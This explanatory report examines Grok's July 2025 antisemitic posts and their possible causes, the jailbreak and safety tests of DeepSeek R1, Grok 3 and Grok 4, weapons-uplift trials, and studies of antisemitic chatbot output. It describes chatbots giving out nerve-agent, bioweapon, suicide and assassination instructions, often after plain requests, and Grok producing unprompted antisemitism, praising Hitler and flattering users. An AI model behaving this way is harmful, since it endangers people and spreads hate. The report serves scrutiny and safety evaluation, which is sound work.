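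The three lines also don't explain the surname remark well. They would lead the bot to copy the tone of a thread, and Torba's comments contained plenty to copy, but the user who posted the screenshot had only asked who the woman was. Unless earlier posts in that thread contained similar jokes, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself. None of the 11 instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, whereas the instruction in May named the subject that Grok then kept raising. In July the subject must have come from either the posts the bot was reading or the material on which xAI had trained the model.

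Outsiders can't check xAI's central claim. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for the line about offending people in xAI's published prompt history and did not find it. That does not refute xAI, because the company said its code had added old instructions separately, and it had been publishing prompts only since May. But xAI had started publishing them so that the public could see what Grok was being told, and the instructions it blamed for the failure were missing. Willison also criticized the company for updating the published version by hand, which allows it to lag behind the one in use.

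### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is the "politically incorrect" line in the prompt revision of 6 July. xAI removed the line on 8 July, which suggests that its engineers suspected it, but it is not among the three lines that the company later blamed. It might also explain the exchange on 5 July, because Informed Comment dates it to the update of 4 July. xAI published its prompts manually, so the line could have been in use for two days before anyone outside the company saw it.

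The New York Times later tested how much system prompts alone could change Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions, written by the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave neutral answers similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

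Prompts alone can therefore change Grok's politics, and without them the model had no marked political slant. But recommending camps is far more extreme than shifting rightward on survey questions. *No Grok No* doubts that the "politically incorrect" line could have made Grok do this, arguing that the same line would not have had that effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The essay predates xAI's disclosure of the other instructions, so it does not directly address them. Its objection still exposes a weakness in the phrase "independent of the underlying language model". xAI may not have changed the model that night, but a model's response to a prompt depends on its training, so instructions that are harmless in one model can be disastrous in another.

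Musk gave two explanations. The first, that Grok was too eager to please, agrees with xAI's statement and explains the replies about Stancil, but not the unprompted insinuations. He gave the second on 12 July, the day of the apology. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the large general model underneath a product, so Musk was blaming the part that xAI had just cleared. He promised that the next foundation model, V7, would be much better.

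The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because Musk's complaint that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler was about steering the model in general and perhaps not about what went wrong on 8 July. Still, bad training material would explain why a model told to be blunt and engaging produced antisemitic tropes, which xAI's statement leaves out. Beacken and Becker (2025), in *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch*, argue that Grok was reproducing tropes from its training data that already circulate widely online, including on X. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered internet text.

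The training material cannot explain why Grok praised Hitler when it did. The tropes had presumably been in its training text for months, and other chatbots that learn from much of the same internet weren't praising Hitler that week.

A more specific theory is that xAI had recently fine-tuned Grok, training it further on a smaller set of examples that perhaps included the "divisive facts" Musk had collected in June. *No Grok No* treats fine-tuning as the most likely cause, with the prompt changes contributing, and also raises emergent misalignment as a possibility. Fine-tuning would explain why the change began around 4 July and why Grok produced tropes that nobody had requested. It doesn't easily explain why the output suddenly worsened on 8 July or why the private version behaved normally. The change was also uneven, as the bot was still criticizing Donald Trump in the same period for gutting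 the National Weather Service. No one outside xAI has produced evidence that the company trained Grok on the material Musk collected.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought the public bot was probably already running Grok 4 in a "soft launch" before the official release. Ringer told the Associated Press (*Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, 2025) that fixing it was "probably going to require retraining the model". If xAI launched Grok 4 that night, Ringer said, it could only add "Band-Aids", such as filters and changes to the prompt.

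The soft-launch theory explains the odd replies from 5 July onwards and why the private version, which would still have been running the older model, was unaffected. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, reports that Walls suspected the same thing for another reason. The bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Read suggests that Grok had learned to imitate Musk and took the imitation too far. However, xAI's statement is incompatible with a change of model, and most reports identify the bot's model as Grok 3. The theory also doesn't explain the collapse on 8 July without some additional cause.

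If xAI's account is accurate, Ringer's prediction about the repair was at least partly wrong. xAI listed no retraining among its repairs, and Grok was back on X, dismissing MechaHitler as a bug, by the time Engadget reported the apology. The instructions were probably the immediate trigger, because deleting them would not have fixed a model that produced such posts regardless of its prompt. But the model may still have been flawed, and Musk's promise of a better one suggests that he thought so.

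The most plausible account combines several of these. The appended instructions explain why the bot became so much worse on one day and only in public. The training text and the posts on X explain where the antisemitism came from. But the instructions, training text and posts don't explain why it had begun to surface by 5 July. The revised prompt is the most likely cause of that, if it was already in use, followed by fine-tuning. xAI could settle the matter by rerunning the same threads with the early June model and with each set of instructions removed, and publishing the results. In its statement, xAI named the three lines but gave none of the ablation results.

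xAI did not abandon the idea behind the changes. The permission to make politically incorrect claims disappeared from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but Grok 4's prompt contained it, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The wording now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* reported. Another revised line allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a particular format. That would have helped with a forced choice between two offensive names.

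### Grok 4's surname

Grok 4 soon had a related fault. When a user's message asked only for its surname, it consistently answered "Hitler". Grok 4 was a different product from the public bot, and xAI said the deleted instructions had never affected it.

xAI traced the answer to a web search that had turned up the MechaHitler meme, so the posts of 8 July had in effect become source material for the new model. xAI had deleted many of the posts from X, but it couldn't delete the screenshots, jokes and news reports about them, and the model treated these as facts about itself. Relying too heavily on a search result was enough to produce the answer, without any instruction to be provocative.

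Because of the same habit of searching, Grok 4 looked up what xAI or Musk had written on a subject when users asked it "What do you think?" It reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that xAI had made it. If asked whom it supported in a conflict, for example, it looked up whom xAI's leaders supported. The Siebel School's *xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot* (2025) quotes a similar explanation that Ringer gave to Fast Company.

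xAI announced its patches on 15 July, and Willison (2025) copied out the new lines of the prompt. For opinions, they required "independent analysis" that did not rest on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". For questions about the model's identity, they ruled out web and X searches, and xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because some users had been requesting the search. Both patches were of the kind that Ringer had called Band-Aids. For the searches for Musk's opinions, xAI also said it intended to correct the model itself, which amounts to admitting that not all of Grok's faults lay in its instructions.

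### Turkey, Poland and the European Commission

The first official response came from Turkey on 9 July. It concerned the bot's insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, rather than antisemitism. The Ankara public prosecutor asked for restrictions on public order grounds, and a criminal court approved them the same day. The Associated Press reported a ban on Grok, but the order seems to have been narrower. According to Ynetnews' *Musk chatbot Grok praised Hitler, blamed the Jews*, the court blocked access to dozens of the bot's posts.

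Poland's complaint also covered Grok's insults to politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital minister, told the broadcaster RMF FM that his ministry would report Grok to the European Commission, which could investigate and fine X. He said freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not artificial intelligence".

Members of the US Congress wrote to Musk on 21 July 2025 to ask whether xAI tests its updates for antisemitism and for the promotion of violence against Jews. They also asked whether there had been warning signs before the May and July updates and, if so, why the company had released the updates anyway. They requested answers by 11 August.

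The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It is examining whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of building Grok into its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That scope is broad enough to cover the posts of July 2025, but the case has focused mostly on a later scandal. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexualized positions. This produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

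On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the investigation as an open test of whether the Commission can enforce the law. The Commission has fined X once under the act, 120 million euros in late 2025, but the fine was unrelated to Grok. It was for the blue checkmarks on users' accounts, which the Commission considered deceptive. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

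## What dangerous instructions did users obtain from new chatbots?

At least three chatbots released in 2025 gave instructions for weapons, drugs or other crimes within two weeks of launch: DeepSeek R1 in January, Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 in July. Researchers tested R1 on a standard set of requests and published a failure rate. The early evidence for the two Grok models comes from a handful of users who described or posted the replies they got. None of these testers reported checking whether the instructions would work.

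### DeepSeek R1

R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. It drew wide attention because it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, reportedly at a small fraction of the usual training cost, and because anyone could download it.

On 31 January 2025, Cisco, an American maker of network equipment that also sells AI security products, published a test it had run with the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. A program searched for jailbreaks and found one for each of the 50 requests, at a total cost of less than $50. People helped to verify the results. The replies included recipes for "chemical concoctions", cybercrime instructions and harassment, according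 to Fortune (2025).

Although 50 requests is a small sample, R1's failure on all of them is unlikely to be a fluke. If R1 could have resisted the program on even 10 percent of such requests, it would have had about a one in 200 chance of failing on all 50. However, the test measured R1's resistance to a determined attack, not how often it would have answered someone who simply asked.

Other models did badly too. Futurism pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 failed on 96 percent of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 36 percent and o1 on 26 percent, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety mechanisms. Llama's score counts against that theory, since Meta's training was conventional and expensive. A reader commenting on Cisco's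 post offered the simpler explanation that DeepSeek had put little or no work into safety controls.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's national standards institute, NIST, published its own evaluation in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an updated R1 from May answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, but it calls the updated R1 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

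CAISI had a political stake in the comparison. Its evaluation responded to a White House plan, and the Commerce Secretary presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates". The models may also have run under different conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran them from downloaded files rather than through the developers' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those files. Those two models may have been protected by classifiers, while DeepSeek's relied only on their training. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 86 percentage points, but the gap isn't purely a difference between the models.

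Running R1 without the company's filters is a realistic test, because many people use it that way. DeepSeek also cannot patch a copy that somebody has already downloaded, whereas xAI can change Grok for everyone when it finds a fault.

### Grok 3

Within about a week of Grok 3's release in February 2025, Linus Ekenstam, the co-founder of a software company, wrote that it had given him "hundreds of pages" of instructions for making chemical weapons, including a list of suppliers. According to The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’*, he also asked it to assassinate Elon Musk, and it produced several plans. It made similar plans for killing other prominent people. Ekenstam said that he and about nine others were trying to reach xAI to have the company remove some of this material or "just turn it off".

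Other users reported receiving advice on making illegal drugs without getting caught, and on 3D-printed firearms. One researcher used what The Daily Dot called an easy jailbreak to obtain a guide to incendiary weapons. An earlier version of Grok had given instructions for homemade explosives in January.

xAI then added guardrails. Ekenstam wrote that "initially triggers now seem to be working", but that it was still possible to work around some of them, as VentureBeat reported. His word "triggers" suggests a filter that reacts to particular subjects or phrases.

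The chemical weapons case rests mostly on Ekenstam's description. A chemist would need the full instructions to assess it, but publishing them would spread what Ekenstam wanted xAI to suppress. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published that August, acknowledges more generally that earlier generations of Grok showed "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity".

*Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI failures, classes the case as an "incident" rather than merely a "hazard". The entry's machine-written explanation is that harm had occurred because Grok had actually given out the instructions. That stretches the meaning of harm, since the entry doesn't mention anyone who was hurt or who tried to make the weapons.

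### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the public bot praised Hitler. On 10 and 11 July, an anonymous user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI, tried it on a range of forbidden subjects. The tester obtained instructions for making two nerve agents and a synthetic opioid, for growing a bacterium that causes a deadly disease, and for suicide. Grok 4 also wrote a guide to building a nuclear weapon, which the tester considered probably the least serious result because ordinary people can't get the material. When the tester asked for extremist propaganda in Arabic, it wrote a long text calling for mass murder.

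The tester insisted that "this isn't a jailbreak situation". The requests used no role-play or gradual escalation, and the most complicated technique was a flimsy excuse. The request that produced the suicide instructions was less direct than the others, so it is a weaker example of Grok answering a plain question. The answers about nerve agents are harder to excuse, because the reasoning summary that Grok 4 displays to users described one of those requests as dangerous and illegal, and the model then researched the subject and answered. It evidently identified the request as harmful, but neither its training nor its instructions reliably made it refuse.

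On 15 July the tester noted that xAI had added rudimentary keyword blocks, which seemed to cover chemical, biological and self-harm requests. A keyword filter checks a message for listed words regardless of its meaning, so it tends to miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. The tester said the new blocks didn't stop any of the methods in the post. The tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff the next day and saw no further changes. The tester also said that xAI had always meant classifiers to catch these requests, but that the classifiers worked poorly.

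The post itself triggered a false positive. LessWrong uses language models to check submissions from new users, and OpenAI's service would not process this one because it might violate the company's usage policy.

One person ran these tests over two days and didn't report how many attempts failed. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, reached a similar conclusion in its own evaluations. Its customer product page, *Grok 4*, warns that the model is "less aligned" than others Microsoft offers directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

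### What users got, and how hard they had to try

The table sorts the reports by subject and by how much effort each result took. A dash means these reports don't cover the subject, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot would have refused.

| Subject | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Automated jailbreak | Little apparent effort | Plain request or flimsy excuse |
| Biological | – | – | Plain request or flimsy excuse |
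| Nuclear | – | – | Plain request or flimsy excuse |
| Explosives and incendiaries | – | Easy jailbreak | – |
| Firearms | – | Little apparent effort | – |
| Drugs | – | Little apparent effort | Plain request or flimsy excuse |
| Self-harm | – | – | Indirect request |
| Violence against named people | – | Plain request | – |
| Cybercrime | Automated jailbreak | – | – |

R1's number is the most alarming, but the Grok results suggest a less careful developer, because a plain question about a nerve agent is among the first things any tester would try.

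### How dangerous were the answers?

A language model can write a wrong recipe as fluently as a correct one, and a reader who needs the recipe will struggle to tell which it is. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of outcomes, from a model that merely fails to refuse to one whose answer is correct, complete and in a workable order. Cisco counted affirmative answers, which is close to the weaker end of that range. The Grok users also showed that the model had answered, but not that its answers were correct. One user reported that Grok 3 had invented and named its own chemical weapon, which was probably fictional.

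Jailbreaks can also make answers worse. Testing a bomb recipe is dangerous, so for *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke them. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent. R1's answers may have become less accurate in the same way. This is less reassuring about Grok 4, which needed hardly any jailbreaking to answer.

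A correct answer may add little if the information is already public. Grok 4 searched the web before answering about a nerve agent, so some of what it wrote was presumably online. But a chatbot also gathers scattered material, puts it in order and answers follow-up questions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) acknowledges that models could "help automate knowledge compilation" for people seeking such weapons. Uplift trials try to measure whether this makes a practical difference.

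In an uplift trial, researchers give two randomly chosen groups the same task and time limit. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the model. Assessors who don't know which group a person belongs to then judge the results. To measure the harm attributable to the missing guardrails in the July failure, researchers would have needed a third group, using Grok 4 with working guardrails, to compare with the group using Grok 4 as xAI released it. The model card reports Grok 4's scores on written tests but no uplift trial.

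The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place that same summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Only four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it.

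That doesn't prove the models were useless, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

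The result was very different on computer-based tasks. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI answered biology problems 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Most (89.6 percent) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models, despite the safeguards.

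The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people acquire only by doing it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), after examining the transcripts from the laboratory trial. The models had frequently given participants bad advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the 2025 result is already out of date.

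*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial with 527 teams covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Uplift was below the study's threshold for concern overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biological weapons were the least worrying category. These results seem to conflict with Zhang's findings, although a threshold for concern and a ratio of correct answers are different measures.

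Uplift also depends on who is asking. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. A trial that recruits only novices would miss this. The methods are still unsettled. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials and found problems at every stage, and the US government was still consulting on a first draft of best practices, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), at the end of November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.)

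### Do refusals matter?

Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about whether Grok 4's answers mattered. One commenter complained that people were confusing brand safety with the causes of existential risk, the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. On this view, a system's danger depends on its capabilities. Commenters on this side argued that anyone can make a base model produce hideous text, and that training it not to doesn't affect whether a later version might take control from people, so a company that skips "safety theater" isn't negligent. When the tester raised self-harm, a commenter on this side replied that the instructions in question clearly weren't causing harm.

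Another commenter agreed that capability matters more than refusals, but still thought that answering a question about nerve gas showed xAI was negligent compared with other developers. A commenter made a better argument after xAI published its model card in August. The company had relied on safeguards and had not argued that Grok 4 was incapable of helping with chemical or biological weapons. The commenter argued that if the safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at something basic that it had tried to do, and either didn't realize this or was lying about it.

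xAI's model card for Grok 4 largely supports that reading. With safeguards removed, the model scored between 60 and 71 percent, depending on the version, on a written test of practical virology. Human experts score 22 percent. xAI cited these "strong dual-use biological capabilities" as its reason for adding narrow filters on biological weapons. It also cautioned that a high score means more capability and "not necessarily increased risk", which is fair given how poorly novices did in the laboratory that summer.

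xAI was not alone in this. By the late summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. A few months earlier, all four companies had said that their models lacked such capabilities.

xAI also reported that its safeguards worked almost perfectly. It tried thousands of harmful requests in six languages, and Grok 4 answered 0 percent of them, or at most 1 percent when the testers added jailbreaks. But *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* notes that the model still did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. Both findings could be true. xAI's test used requests that showed a clear intention to commit a crime, and its policy tells Grok to refuse those. Someone who asks how to make a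 nerve agent without mentioning a victim hasn't stated any such intention. If that explains the difference, the 0 percent is accurate but leaves out the kind of question that the LessWrong tester had asked in July.

The company's target for such requests was also loose. In its safety framework, it aimed to keep the answer rate on restricted questions below one in 20. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized the framework for not specifying whether this included jailbreaks. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

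The skeptical commenter was probably right about mass-casualty weapons in July 2025. Hong and colleagues gave novices access to comparable models without classifiers for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and nearly all of them failed. Someone who had a few pages about a nerve agent, but no laboratory and no way to check what the pages said, is unlikely to have got much further.

The argument is much weaker for suicide, or for a plan to kill a particular person, because these don't require a laboratory or rare skills. Uplift is also a poor measure here, because a person in crisis may not lack information, and a refusal with a kind reply can still delay them, which may be what they need. The tester mostly agreed with the skeptic about catastrophe and regarded self-harm as the most serious problem in the results.

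If danger depends on capability, refusals become more valuable as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current models, as of 2026, can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from DNA that companies make to order. Mid-2025 models often got comparable steps wrong, which gave some accidental protection. Developers now have to provide that protection deliberately, which is hard for a company that can't yet block plainly worded harmful requests.

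People try to misuse these systems, though their intent isn't always clear. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes the users as scientists. A terrorist would be unlikely to write a grant application, so the applicants may have been doing legitimate, if risky, research. Whatever their intent, scientists can make better use of a model's advice than the novices in most uplift trials.

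A chatbot's refusals also protect less when people can get the same help elsewhere. Someone Claude turns away can download a model such as R1. Some developers account for this in their safety tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much a new model, Beam, and an already available one, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Beam helped less, though the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is a reasonable way to measure how much one more release adds to the risk. But if every developer compares its model with the most permissive one already available, a release like R1 lowers the standard for all of them.

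## How common is antisemitic output outside the well-known incidents?

As far as anyone can measure, chatbots very rarely produce antisemitic abuse in ordinary use, but they often fail to challenge users' antisemitic ideas. The evidence comes from studies in which researchers choose the questions in advance, or collect replies in bulk, and count the unremarkable results as well as the alarming ones. The studies don't all count the same thing, so their percentages are hard to compare.

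### Four measures of antisemitic output

A chatbot may fail to recognize antisemitism. For example, it might summarize an essay claiming that Jews control the banks without mentioning that the claim is false. A chatbot agrees with antisemitism when prompted if it answers yes when a user asks whether Jews control the banks, or writes a speech saying so on request.

A chatbot's output can also contain milder stereotypes that are visible only across many responses. One story about a brilliant, chilly lawyer named Horowitz is unobjectionable, but a hundred such stories would amount to a stereotype. A chatbot may also produce abuse that the user didn't ask for. In July 2025, a user asked Grok only to identify a woman, and it added an insinuation about her surname.

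### Recognizing antisemitism and answering it

The broadest test of whether chatbots recognize antisemitism is the AI Index of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL). According to *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), ADL researchers held more than 25,000 chats with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama between August and October 2025. The chats covered 37 topics in three categories. "Anti-Jewish" meant classic tropes and Holocaust denial, "anti-Zionist" meant antisemitism aimed at Zionists or Zionism, and "extremist" meant the narratives of extremist movements, only some of which concern Jews. The researchers used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, documents to summarize and images to interpret. People and AI models scored the answers. To score well, a chatbot had to detect the harmful theory and argue against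 it.

Of the six models tested, Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok lowest, with 21, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford …'*. All six had gaps. They generally handled old antisemitic tropes better than anti-Zionist or extremist material. They did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries.

Grok got full marks on the survey questions about anti-Jewish bias and nearly full marks on those about anti-Zionist bias, yet it scored zero on five of the 15 tests (presumably one for each pairing of a category with a format). ADL described the zeros as a "complete failure to recognize harmful material". A model that has learned to reject a claim in a survey can still summarize a text that makes the claim, because it can give a faithful account of the text without judging it. The survey answers suggest that Grok could reject at least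 the anti-Jewish theories when asked for its view, but didn't do so when it had another task.

Grok's headline score of 21 doesn't separate answers that endorsed a hateful theory from less serious failures, such as summarizing the theory's arguments without a warning or counterarguments. A historian working on 1930s pamphlets might want such a summary. The score therefore doesn't mean that 79 percent of Grok's answers were antisemitic.

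How well a model recognizes antisemitism also depends on what it has been told to look for. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn tested recognition alone by giving eight openly available models a written definition and asking them to identify antisemitic content. All eight did better when the prompt guided them through the definition step by step.

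### The same questions in Persian

In March 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, ADL asked GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 questions in English and Persian about the war and antisemitism. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026), published that July, reports that every model named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. The researchers gave no scores and compared the answers by reading them, starting from summaries by GPT-4.1.

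ADL says its study collected 800 responses by asking eight prompts ten times per model in each language, but eight prompts would give only 640. The total is probably right and the number of prompts wrong, because ten prompts would give 800 and the appendix refers to a "Prompt 10".

One question was whether recent American behavior towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini identified the word as an antisemitic trope when asked in English, but mostly discussed national interests and strategy when asked in Persian. The Persian equivalent is a common insult, and ADL suggests that models learn the usage from Persian text, which has far less material identifying and rejecting antisemitism than English text. Native speakers who label training examples might not recognize the word as antisemitic either.

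The contrast was weaker when Grok was asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews". In English, Grok flatly rejected the idea and said it echoed conspiracy theories. In one Persian reply, it said he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", which leaves some room for the idea. But all three Persian replies that ADL prints reject the claim, and two of them warn that the phrase can be offensive or antisemitic.

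ADL also found differences unrelated to antisemitism. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none, and some of Claude's Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical. ADL rightly separates these gaps in knowledge from the reluctance to name a slur, since nobody can defend the gaps as cultural differences. In ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), Daniel Kelley, who directs its technology center, said that a chatbot giving such different answers in two languages is "not the same product".

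The translation is a weak point, especially because the study is about how firmly a model words its answers, and a translator could soften or sharpen that wording. Gemini translated all the Persian answers, including its own, and a native speaker checked only the main examples and a random sample of 20.

### Writing it on request

Some older models readily wrote abuse about Jews and many other groups when researchers asked for it. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly told Google's PaLM 2 to make a sentence about a group of people more toxic. The test covered 1,266 national, ethnic and religious groups, with two starting sentences for each and 30 combinations of settings. Of the 75,960 runs, 70,477 (93 percent) produced at least one toxic text about some group, not necessarily Jews.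 The researchers had set PaLM 2's filters to their most permissive level, which should still have blocked anything the filters rated as highly unsafe. PaLM 2 blocked 23.8 percent of the first requests about religious groups but only 5.41 percent of those about ethnic groups.

The models often added target groups that no starting sentence had mentioned, such as women and immigrants. Calls for extermination or deportation frequently targeted Jews. Across the models tested, 10,484 of the texts contained the word "Holocaust", and 94.9 percent of those misrepresented the event by denying it or blaming Jews for it. Another language model made that count, but the researchers checked 200 of the texts by hand and got a similar result.

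GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, contemporaries of PaLM 2, resisted the test, so such failures were not inevitable with the technology of the time. Google strengthened PaLM 2's guardrails after the researchers reported the problem, and developers have since replaced all these models. The 93 percent figure also doesn't describe ordinary use, because every run began with a request for hateful text.

Some models still produced antisemitic output in late 2025. In ADL's AI Index, some responded to fairly simple requests by writing scripts for YouTube characters who blamed economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks". ADL gives this as an example and does not report how often it happened.

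ADL's earlier report, *Generating Hate* (March 2025), measured agreement more directly. Researchers queried GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama 8,600 times each, asking how far they agreed with a series of statements. All four showed some bias against Jews and Israel. Llama showed the most bias overall, while GPT and Claude showed the most against Israel. Less than a year later, Claude was the best model in the Index at countering anti-Zionist theories. Anthropic may have improved it in between, but the earlier test also had models pick a number on a scale of agreement, which gave them no opportunity to explain why a statement was wrong.

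### Stereotypes without insults

Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead, two Israeli researchers, looked for prejudice in text that contains no hostility. For *From Myth to Model* (2026), they had GPT-4 Turbo list names for American adults, 126 typically Jewish (such as Gabriel Horowitz) and 126 not (such as Kyle White). The model then wrote a 100-word biography for each name, playing a novelist who is good at choosing names to suit characters. Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that the researchers removed the names and all references to religion before a different model rated the characters.

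The raters never saw a Jewish name, but they rated the characters who had started with one as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and as less warm and likable. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports the same pattern with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral, and Jeffay adds that a comparison with people in the United States gave similar results. When the researchers asked which fictional characters best fitted the two profiles, the matches for the Jewish one included Sherlock Holmes, Michael Corleone and Hannibal Lecter, while those for the other included Charlie Brown, Bilbo Baggins and Marge Simpson.

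Much of this stereotype is flattering, which is partly why a guardrail wouldn't catch it. A hate-speech classifier wouldn't block a biography of a gifted surgeon who neglects his friends. Gutman and Gilead argue that such associations are hard to detect or regulate because they often don't show until a particular prompt brings them out. But conspiracy theorists have long described Jews in the same way, as clever, powerful and cold, so a model with this stereotype has absorbed part of that older prejudice.

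The novelist's role invites stereotyping because it implies that names should suit characters. According to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, the researchers reply that developers train models to suppress offensive answers, so a direct question would not reveal the bias. That justifies using the method to find out whether the association exists, but the method doesn't show how often the association affects a job reference or a school essay. The biographies also included jobs and home towns, so part of the difference in warmth may come from readers' views of, say, lawyers. In that case, the stereotype would have entered through the choice of job. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and the result may not hold for its successors.

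### Abuse that nobody asked for

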